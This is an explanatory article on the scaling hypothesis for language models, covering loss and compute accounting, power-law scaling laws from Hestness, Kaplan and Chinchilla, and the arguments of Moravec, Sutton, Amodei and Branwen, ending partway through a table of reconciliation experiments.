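# The Scaling Hypothesis and the Start of the Scaling Era: GPT-2, the Investment Case and the Dispute over Pure Scale

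## What is scaled, and how progress is measured

The scaling hypothesis is the view that AI systems become more capable chiefly because developers take a simple, general learning system, give it more adjustable parts and more data, and use more computation to train it. The idea drew wide attention through OpenAI's GPT series of language models, especially GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Researchers still dispute how much of the progress since then is due to scaling.

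### Networks, tokens and loss

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding them through many successive layers. The adjustable numbers inside the network, mostly multipliers, are its parameters. They start at random values, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the output slightly less wrong. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into them. A model's size is its number of parameters, N.

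A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software splits the text into them before the model processes it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher one. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label it by hand, and ordinary web pages can serve as training material.

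Loss measures how badly the predictions go. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and a tiny probability for it costs a great deal. Researchers average this over many tokens, usually in text that the model did not meet during training, and they call the result cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit:

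1 nat = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.443 bits

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. For blind guessing from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists a loss of 10.373 nats, which is ln 32,000.

Mixing units can badly distort a comparison. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential essay from the months after GPT-3's release, gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and GPT-3's as about 1.73, and concludes that the loss had halved. But 3.3 is in bits (it is the base-2 logarithm of 10), while 1.73 comes from a formula in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Some papers also report loss per character and others per token, and those figures can't be compared directly either.

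Loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect reader could not fully predict text. Its lower limit is the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that remains. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calculates the expected loss of a very simple learner that estimates fixed token probabilities by counting D samples. That loss is the entropy plus roughly V/2D, where V is the vocabulary size, so more data reduces only the second term.

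Nearly all the models in this history are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position in the text draws a weighted mix of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. In a language model, a mask hides later positions so that the model can't see the text it has to predict. Older recurrent networks had to process a text one position at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions of a training text at once, which suits chips built for parallel work.

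Pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, is next-token prediction on a large body of text. Everything after it is post-training. Developers may train the model on examples of instructions and good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths or coding problems and receives a reward when it gets them right. Older compute figures can leave out post-training. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), for example, excluded it when comparing several families of models, partly because it was only a small fraction of the total compute. Leaving it out is riskier now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they generate answers, although more compute for pretraining also still helps.

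### Counting compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a transformer, C follows closely from the model's size N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues get the six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then runs the calculation backwards to find which way each parameter should move. This backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward one, which adds 4. The formula ignores the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, also ignore attention,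 and say that it typically takes less than 10 percent of the compute in the models they compare.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and its training run covered 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues start from a slightly more exact 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. One such machine would have needed about ten years to train the model. Dividing 3.15 × 10²³ by 8.64 × 10¹⁹ gives 3,646 petaflop/s-days, which matches the published figure to within rounding.

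D counts every token processed in training, including repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes D as the number of unique tokens multiplied by one plus the number of repetitions. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than half of one pass over its filtered copy of Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web. When developers publish no compute figure for a model, outsiders have to guess D, and any error causes a proportional error in C. *Inverse Scaling* assumes 28 billion tokens for GPT-2, an estimate of the size of its training text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that gives about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If OpenAI trained on the text several times, the true figure is several times higher.

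The same C can also produce very different models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla, which was four times smaller than Gopher and trained on four times more tokens, performed better with the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for GPT-3. Parameter count alone is therefore an ambiguous measure of scale, which is a good reason to compare training runs by compute.

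### Power laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from N, D or C, and the formula is usually a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor, A is a constant and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. C may stand for compute, data or model size.

In the simplest case, the loss has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. If a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 3.00 nats, 2 billion parameters give 2.85, 4 billion give 2.71 and 8 billion give 2.57. Each doubling cuts the loss by the same 5 percent, but the absolute reduction gets smaller, and each doubling requires twice as many extra parameters as the one before. Halving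 the loss to 1.50 would take more than thirteen doublings, roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in size.

On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal multiplications. Each doubling of the model moves the point the same distance to the right, and each 5 percent cut in loss moves it the same distance down, so the points lie on a straight line with slope −α. If the loss has a floor, L∞, the line is straight only after subtracting it: log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C. The straight line makes it tempting to train a few small models, fit a line to their results and extend it to predict the loss of a model that nobody has built yet.

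Whether the line continues is an empirical question. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such laws as local descriptions, since different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Theory provides little basis for predicting whether the line will continue, because according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), the reason cross-entropy follows a power law at all "remains unclear".

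### Pure scale and algorithmic progress

Loss can fall through pure scale or algorithmic progress. Pure scale means keeping the same design and training method but using more parameters, data and compute. Algorithmic progress means improving the method so that it reaches the same result with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the required compute falls. If an old method needs 4 × 10²² FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs 10²², the gain is 4.

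The transformer is an example of algorithmic progress. On a standard English–German translation test, Vaswani and colleagues report a score of 27.3 for their smaller model, trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The best earlier single model in their comparison scored 26.0 and used 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The transformer scored higher with a sixth of the compute, so compute efficiency on this test improved at least sixfold.

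Clean examples of pure scale are hard to find. GPT-3 comes close, because Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and made the model more than a hundred times larger. But they also altered the attention pattern in some layers, trained a classifier to pick out better web pages, removed near-duplicate documents and added collections of books. Each of these changes may have improved the model, so attributing the whole difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to size may overstate the effect of scale.

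### Four claims under one name

People who say that they believe in scaling may mean any of four things:

- The loss claim: loss falls predictably as scale grows.
- The capability claim: useful abilities grow as loss falls.
- The historical claim: scale has been the main driver of progress so far.
- The sufficiency claim: further scaling of known methods is enough to reach human-level AI.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next. Loss is an average over all text, most of it routine, so an ability that matters a great deal to a reader may barely affect it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right person, which would beat a model that picks between them at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Someone can therefore accept the loss claim, and every point on the curve, but doubt the capability claim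 and ask which abilities, if any, the next 0.02 bits will bring.

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Across the GPT-3 family of models, the loss stayed close to the predicted power law for two further orders of magnitude of compute, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76 percent right zero-shot (without seeing any examples of the task), up from the previous record of 68 percent. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it got about 51 percent even with examples, when random guessing would get 50 percent. The claim that capability improves with scale therefore held up well on average but was unreliable for any particular task.

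Someone could accept both of these claims and still reject the historical one, arguing that larger models do get better but that better designs, cleaner data and new training methods contributed more to progress over the period in question. A loss curve for a single recipe can't settle this, because the methods are the same along the whole curve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with this view in Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, an interview about his book on the scaling era. He acknowledges the algorithmic breakthroughs but names the growth in training compute, by some estimates fourfold every year, as the big contributor.

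Patel accepts the historical claim without committing to the sufficiency claim. In the same conversation he is sceptical that human-level AI is just around the corner, and he expects shortages of energy and chips to end the fourfold growth by 2030 at the latest. He leaves open whether AI will reach human level before then. One could also consistently credit algorithms with most of the progress to date and still think that today's methods need only more compute.

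Brown and colleagues accepted the loss claim and, with the exceptions they listed, the capability claim, but they wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". Their training objective weighted every token equally, regardless of its importance, and the model had no experience of the world beyond text. They also thought a useful assistant might have to take actions towards a goal rather than only make predictions. They suggested learning objectives from people, reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers have since adopted all of these, which makes the sufficiency claim ambiguous. If "known methods" means the GPT-3 recipe, Brown and colleagues already doubted the claim in 2020. If it also includes reinforcement learning, their objection no longer applies, and the claim needs separate evidence.

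## The scaling hypothesis and the argument for it

The sufficiency claim depends on what counts as a known method, and the people who first argued for scaling disagreed about that. Some expected cheap computing power to help researchers find the right methods. Others believed that the right method already existed and only needed enlarging.

### Raw computing power

The argument is much older than language models. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec worked on computer vision as a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he claimed that AI was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too slow.

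He reached this figure by comparing a computer with the human visual system. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye takes in about ten images per second, and Moravec estimated from the thickness of the visual cortex that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to each image:

10⁶ × 10³ × 10 = 10¹⁰ pixel operations per second

The PDP-10, a typical computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million pixels. That is 6,250 pixel operations per second, too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. A second estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that could each switch a thousand times a second, also gave a factor of roughly a million. Both estimates are crude. The second treats a neuron as an on-off switch, and Moravec cut the first by a factor of ten because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

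He proposed getting the missing power. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall faster soon and thought that within ten years a million dollars would buy enough. He compared AI to early aviation, where a strong engine could get a poor design into the air and engineers could refine it afterwards: "With enough power anything will fly." Researchers would use the power to try schemes that were too slow to run in 1976 and improve the ones that worked. People would still have to write the programs. He sketched a machine in which some processors would handle low-level vision, others would handle geometry, and others would run a program for abstract reasoning.

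An unsigned reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in a computer directory under McCarthy's initials. It agreed that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in power, but doubted that existing ideas would be good enough even with a billionfold one. Its best objection used Moravec's own estimates, by which a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in about 9. If speed was all that was missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person but took hours to process each image.

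That objection is fair for programs that people write, but it works less well against programs that a computer has to find by training. Ignoring its lack of memory, a PDP-10 running a million operations per second would need about four days to produce a single token with GPT-3. Training GPT-3 would take it ten billion years, so nobody in 1976 could have run that experiment, even slowly.

Moravec's ten-year forecast failed, partly because nobody paid for the hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second until around 1990. By 2004 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) had made an early version of the historical claim,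 arguing that AI performance tends to improve at the pace that researchers get faster hardware. It's hard to infer a cause from that pattern because faster hardware also helps people discover better algorithms. Moravec was counting on this, and writes that the growing computer "would be a platform to evolve the algorithms".

### General methods and the big blob of compute

In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton published a more general version of the argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress later stalls, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that uses more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers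 had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton explains the pattern by noting that computing becomes much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers who treat their compute as fixed can improve their results only by adding knowledge, while general methods improve as computing gets cheaper. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford designing specialised networks, only for a simple system with far more pretraining compute to beat them in early 2021.

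The general method won in all of Sutton's examples. A fair test would also count the general methods that researchers scaled up without success, and he lists none. His example from computer vision is also less clear-cut than the others, because the winning networks still used convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture and so builds in a human insight about images. Sutton also doesn't go as far as the scaling hypothesis. He doesn't predict how much a given increase in compute will help or claim that existing methods are enough, and search matters as much to him as learning. He has since become a critic of language models.

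Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had written a similar argument in a memo that he dates to 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he went through it with Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new techniques don't matter very much, he said, and only a few things do. He recalled seven:

- raw compute
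- the quantity of data
- the quality and distribution of the data, which needs to be broad
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counted as two and which keep the calculations numerically stable in a large training run

Some of these overlap, since training longer or on more data also uses more compute. But data quality and the objective involve much more than size. Amodei illustrated the need for breadth with OpenAI's first GPT model, GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow range of literary text. Getting better at predicting that text did not carry over well to other kinds, and he saw real generalisation only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. Next-token prediction is one objective that scales, and rewarding a model for reaching a goal is another.

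These conditions make the hypothesis more useful to a developer but harder to refute, because anyone can blame a disappointing large model on narrow data or a poor objective. They also make the historical claim less clear, since two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether scale was responsible. For example, Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out better web pages for GPT-3's training data. This step addressed an item on Amodei's list, but someone who reserves the word "scaling" for pure scale would call it an improvement in method.

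Amodei considers his hypothesis basically the same as Sutton's, but the two hypotheses treat human knowledge differently. Sutton wants AI systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Training on text gives a language model a vast amount of what people have discovered, even though no programmer enters that knowledge by hand.

Amodei gave a shorter version at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, mentioning only more computation, more data and "relatively simple algorithms".

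### The strong form and the weak form

Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* under that pseudonym, at first rejected the idea. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), he recalled first reading Moravec in the mid-2000s and thinking it "ludicrous" that a big enough supercomputer would bring the correct algorithm into existence. He slowly changed his mind as neural networks grew and spread to new tasks. He came to regard GPT-3 as the "crucial test", because a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 should have been unimpressive if scaling was bogus. He had expected the gains to flatten by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not flattened at GPT-3's 175 billion.

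*The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes two forms of the view. The strong form holds that once researchers find a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly to different problems, they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks in the data. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. The strong form is close to the sufficiency claim, but requires that someone first find the architecture. Branwen thought attention and convolution already qualified.

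In 2020, Branwen attributed the weak form to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It holds that researchers have to find the right algorithms one at a time, in effect reproducing a mammalian brain module by module. Each module can scale and will need a great deal of compute, but people must still invent and tune it. Branwen guessed that this would take DeepMind another decade or two. He inferred the view largely from the laboratory's projects and attributed it mainly to its co-founder Demis Hassabis, but said he was unsure about another co-founder, Shane Legg. Moravec's position in 1976 was closer to the weak form, since he wanted more computing power partly to find better programs.

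Both forms predict that a larger version of a good module will work better, so a falling loss curve is not evidence for one over the other. They differ on how many inventions are still missing. GPT-3 was evidence for the strong form because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability that nobody had designed into it. Branwen calls this meta-learning, and argues that a broad sample of the web contains so many different tasks that learning a general way to pick up the task at hand becomes easier than learning each one separately. Amodei told Patel about a similar moment in the transition from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. Amodei described its performance as "not great", but the model had never seen that exact problem.

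Other predictions of the strong form have done less well. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen forecast in 2022 that scale would make vision models robust to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) and that large models would come to learn continually. In later notes, he concedes that the first prediction remains unproven and that continual learning is not yet in practical use, though he thinks research supports the second prediction.

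### From prediction to understanding

The strong form needs a reason why a system that only predicts text should learn more than the surface of text. Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that people rely on facts, logic and cause and effect when they write, so their writing carries traces of all of these, and a model that predicts the text well enough must learn them too. He describes the order in which this might happen, measuring loss in bits per character. His figures are illustrative and draw on watching small networks train.

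| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 possible bytes are equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Pronouns and genre; samples sound human for a few sentences |
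| About 0.7 | Branwen's figure for a human reader |

The model learns easy patterns first because they occur in every line, and learning them greatly reduces the loss. After that, a growing share of its avoidable errors occur where a good prediction requires a fact, a consistent story or an inference. If a character puts ice cream in the freezer, for example, the model should predict that it will freeze, not melt. Training rewards any reduction in loss, so it keeps pushing the model to learn these harder cases. Branwen concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

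His pronoun example shows how small the numbers become. The sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" has 73 characters. Suppose that one model knows that Janelle is "she" and gives the word a probability of nearly 1, which costs nothing. Another has no idea and gives "he" and "she" a half each, which costs 1 bit. If the two models do equally well on the rest of the sentence, the difference is

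1 bit ÷ 73 characters ≈ 0.014 bits per character

In a text with one such pronoun every 730 characters, the difference would be 0.0014 bits per character. Branwen estimates that errors such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

Training can pick up even such a faint signal, because the error at the word "she" is a full bit and training corrects the model at that word. The average is small only because such words are rare, so the model needs enough examples of them. The shape of the loss is a bigger problem. A model that confidently expected "he" and gave "she" a probability of 1 percent would lose 6.6 bits. Learning to give the two words equal odds removes 5.6 of them, and working out who Janelle is removes only the last one. Even a correct guess is weak evidence that the model has worked this out, since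 it could get this sentence right just by associating the name "Janelle" with "she".

Branwen's order of learning is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a model reaches the last stage. In his 2022 follow-up, he adds that a GPT model memorises an enormous number of facts before learning reasoning becomes worthwhile. Facts reduce the loss a lot, while reasoning improves next-token prediction only "once in a great while". The web contains so many facts that a model could still be memorising them when its data or compute runs out.

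Branwen argues that a network would learn a general procedure instead of memorising answers because memorising eventually takes up too much space. He thinks a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so memorising them all may well take less space. But there are more than eight billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and only a general method will work. This helps explain why more varied data might produce better reasoning. It also means a model that has seen too few hard cases can end up, as Branwen puts it, with "a low loss but missed important pieces of the desired solution".

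The argument is weakest at the comparison with people. Branwen asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts every possible text as well as a person does, including exam questions and conversations. That would be hard to deny, but the loss of 0.7 in his argument is an average, and a model can match a person's average without matching the person on every text. It might make up for poor reasoning by remembering far more names and dates than any reader.

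GPT-3 may already have been such a model. Its loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or about 0.6 bits per character at roughly four characters per token, slightly better than Branwen's figure for people. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different texts. Still, GPT-3 did barely better than guessing on WiC, the test of word meanings, so even a loss close to the human level would not have guaranteed an ability that people have.

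The human figure is very uncertain. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. By 1996, a method that only counted sequences of characters had reached 1.46, close to the top of that range, though nobody would say that it understood English. Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen guesses from scattered benchmarks that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a human, and that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute. Depending on which baseline is right, GPT-3 had either already passed the human level or was still that far from it.

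### Whether the loss can get low enough

Branwen himself had doubts about the argument, which struck him as "admitting neither confutation nor conviction" because it shows what a very low loss would imply without showing that any real model could reach one. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that solve AI in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. He lists several ways in which language models might have proved equally impractical. There might not be enough text in the world for rare, subtle patterns to stand out from the noise, or the models might have to be impossibly large. The architecture might also be incapable of abstraction, in which case the loss would level off at a poor value however much anyone spent.

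The worry about data remains unresolved. Amodei acknowledged to Patel that models train on trillions of tokens while humans never see trillions of words, and he called this a genuine puzzle. He suggests that pretraining lies between human learning and human evolution, since a network starts from random numbers and a brain does not. He thinks the difference probably doesn't matter. But if text runs short, models trained this way will reach a limit that children don't face.

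Branwen estimated that training with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020. He expected this to fall to about $1 billion by 2038, assuming that the cost of a given result halves every 16 months. That rate depends on better algorithms as well as cheaper hardware, so even Branwen, who proposed the strong form of the hypothesis, relied on algorithmic progress to make the training affordable.

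He was least worried about the architecture. He suspected that older recurrent networks would have worked too, and that transformers were mainly a more efficient way to get the same result. If he is right, the choice of architecture matters more for how efficiently intelligence can be achieved than for whether it can be achieved at all. But he had no recurrent network of GPT-3's size as evidence.

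GPT-3's performance finally persuaded Branwen, who could not have predicted it from the argument alone. In the essay, he asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively where these abilities would appear, and answered, "Not that I know of." Amodei similarly told Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that there is "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years of scaling will be like the last ten.

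## Scaling laws: how loss falls with model size, data and compute

The measurements behind that inference go back at least to 2001, when Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained simple programs on larger and larger parts of a billion-word collection of text to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, note that the average error in that study appears to follow a power law. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites the 2001 study as an early case of a method that does badly with little data but overtakes its rivals when there is a lot.

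### Power laws in four fields

Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They trained strong existing networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the one before. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the smallest error on examples held back from training. This took about 50 years of processor time.

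In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The last column below shows how much more data would halve the error, calculated from the exponent and ignoring any floor.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language, by word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Language, by character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
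| Images | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |

Theory had led researchers to expect error to fall with an exponent of 0.5 or 1 as data grew. At 0.5, four times as much data would halve the error. Language models improved far more slowly. But the exponent also depends on how researchers score a model. For the same image networks, it was 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when a correct answer among the first five guesses counted.

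Better methods lowered the curves without making them steeper. Two different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent for word prediction. Switching the training algorithm to Adam cut the character model's loss by about 5 percent at every data size. With an exponent of about 0.095, achieving the same cut by adding data would take 1.7 times as much, whatever the starting amount. If all improvements worked like this, developers with better methods would need less data to reach a given loss, but each further percentage cut would still require the same proportional increase in data. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, but most of their language and speech models were recurrent networks, and they did not test transformers.

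The power law held only in the middle of each curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. Models that were too small stopped benefiting from more data. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Some of the larger language models also had a higher loss than the power law predicted, but Hestness and colleagues could usually close much of the gap by adjusting the training settings, so a bend in a scaling curve can mean that the largest models were trained badly.

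### Kaplan's three laws

Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, carried out a similar study on transformers and varied model size and compute as well as data. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted three laws, with loss in nats:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

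Compute, C, is measured in petaflop/s-days. Each law assumes that nothing else limits the model's performance, so the law for size requires plenty of data and long training, and the law for compute requires the best model size for each compute budget. A model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid a penalty in loss. The model's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers.

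The most influential result concerned how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this seems to contradict the laws themselves, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for size. The explanation lies in another of Kaplan's formulas, which gives the loss after S training steps when data is plentiful:

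L(N, S) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The second term, the penalty for stopping early, is 1 nat after 2,100 steps, 0.17 after 21,000 and 0.03 after 210,000. Most of the benefit of longer training therefore comes quickly, and after that a bigger model is a better use of compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to train very large models and stop well before the loss levelled off, and developers largely did. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG differed greatly in size, but each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

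### A worked example: GPT-3

Brown and colleagues extended the compute curve with GPT-3 and its smaller relatives. Their fit, again with C in petaflop/s-days, was

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives

L = 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73 nats

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, a reduction of about 10 percent. The formula predicts a loss of 1.55 nats at ten times GPT-3's compute, 1.39 at a hundred times and 1.24 at a thousand times. The first tenfold increase removes 0.18 nats, while the third removes only 0.15 and requires a hundred times as much additional compute.

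Kaplan's law for model size provides a separate check on Branwen's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, which mixed bits with nats. For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters it gives

(8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30 nats

This matches the figure converted from bits, so the drop to 1.73 was 25 percent. OpenAI would have needed about 5,000 times GPT-3's compute to halve GPT-2's loss, assuming the curve continued that far.

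Another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 28 percent, slightly more than the 25 percent cut from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Branwen expected a cut of about 30 percent, but the mistake made this seem a smaller step than the earlier one. Correcting the mistake strengthens his broader point that small reductions in loss can bring important new abilities, since GPT-3's abilities came with half the reduction he thought. But it also makes the effects of the next reduction harder to predict.

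### Chinchilla's correction

In late 2021, DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* reported that losses for the smaller models in its Gopher family, from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, lay roughly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. On many collections of text, the full 280-billion-parameter model did clearly worse than the line predicted. Either the model needed more training or the trend no longer followed a power law at that size.

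DeepMind soon had evidence that Gopher needed more training. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best use of compute in three ways. First, they found the run with the lowest loss at each of many levels of compute. Second, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses.

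| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

A developer with a thousand times more compute would make the model 155 times larger on Kaplan's advice and about 32 times larger on Hoffmann's. The formula was

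L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor, the second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of training on a limited amount of data. Unlike Kaplan's laws, this formula does not predict that loss will eventually reach zero.

The researchers then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but used about the same amount of training compute. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, and its smaller size meant it took much less compute to run.

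The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokenizer. In a smaller test without those differences, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. The model close to the size they recommended (2.8 billion parameters) performed better than the one close to the size Kaplan's rule recommended (4.7 billion).

### Why the two studies disagreed

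Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for every model, spread over about 130 billion tokens. When they measured the loss early in a run, the learning rate was still high, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

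In later experiments, this sensible explanation accounted for little of the gap. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the set-up one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's method | 0.84–0.86 |
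| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50–0.52 |

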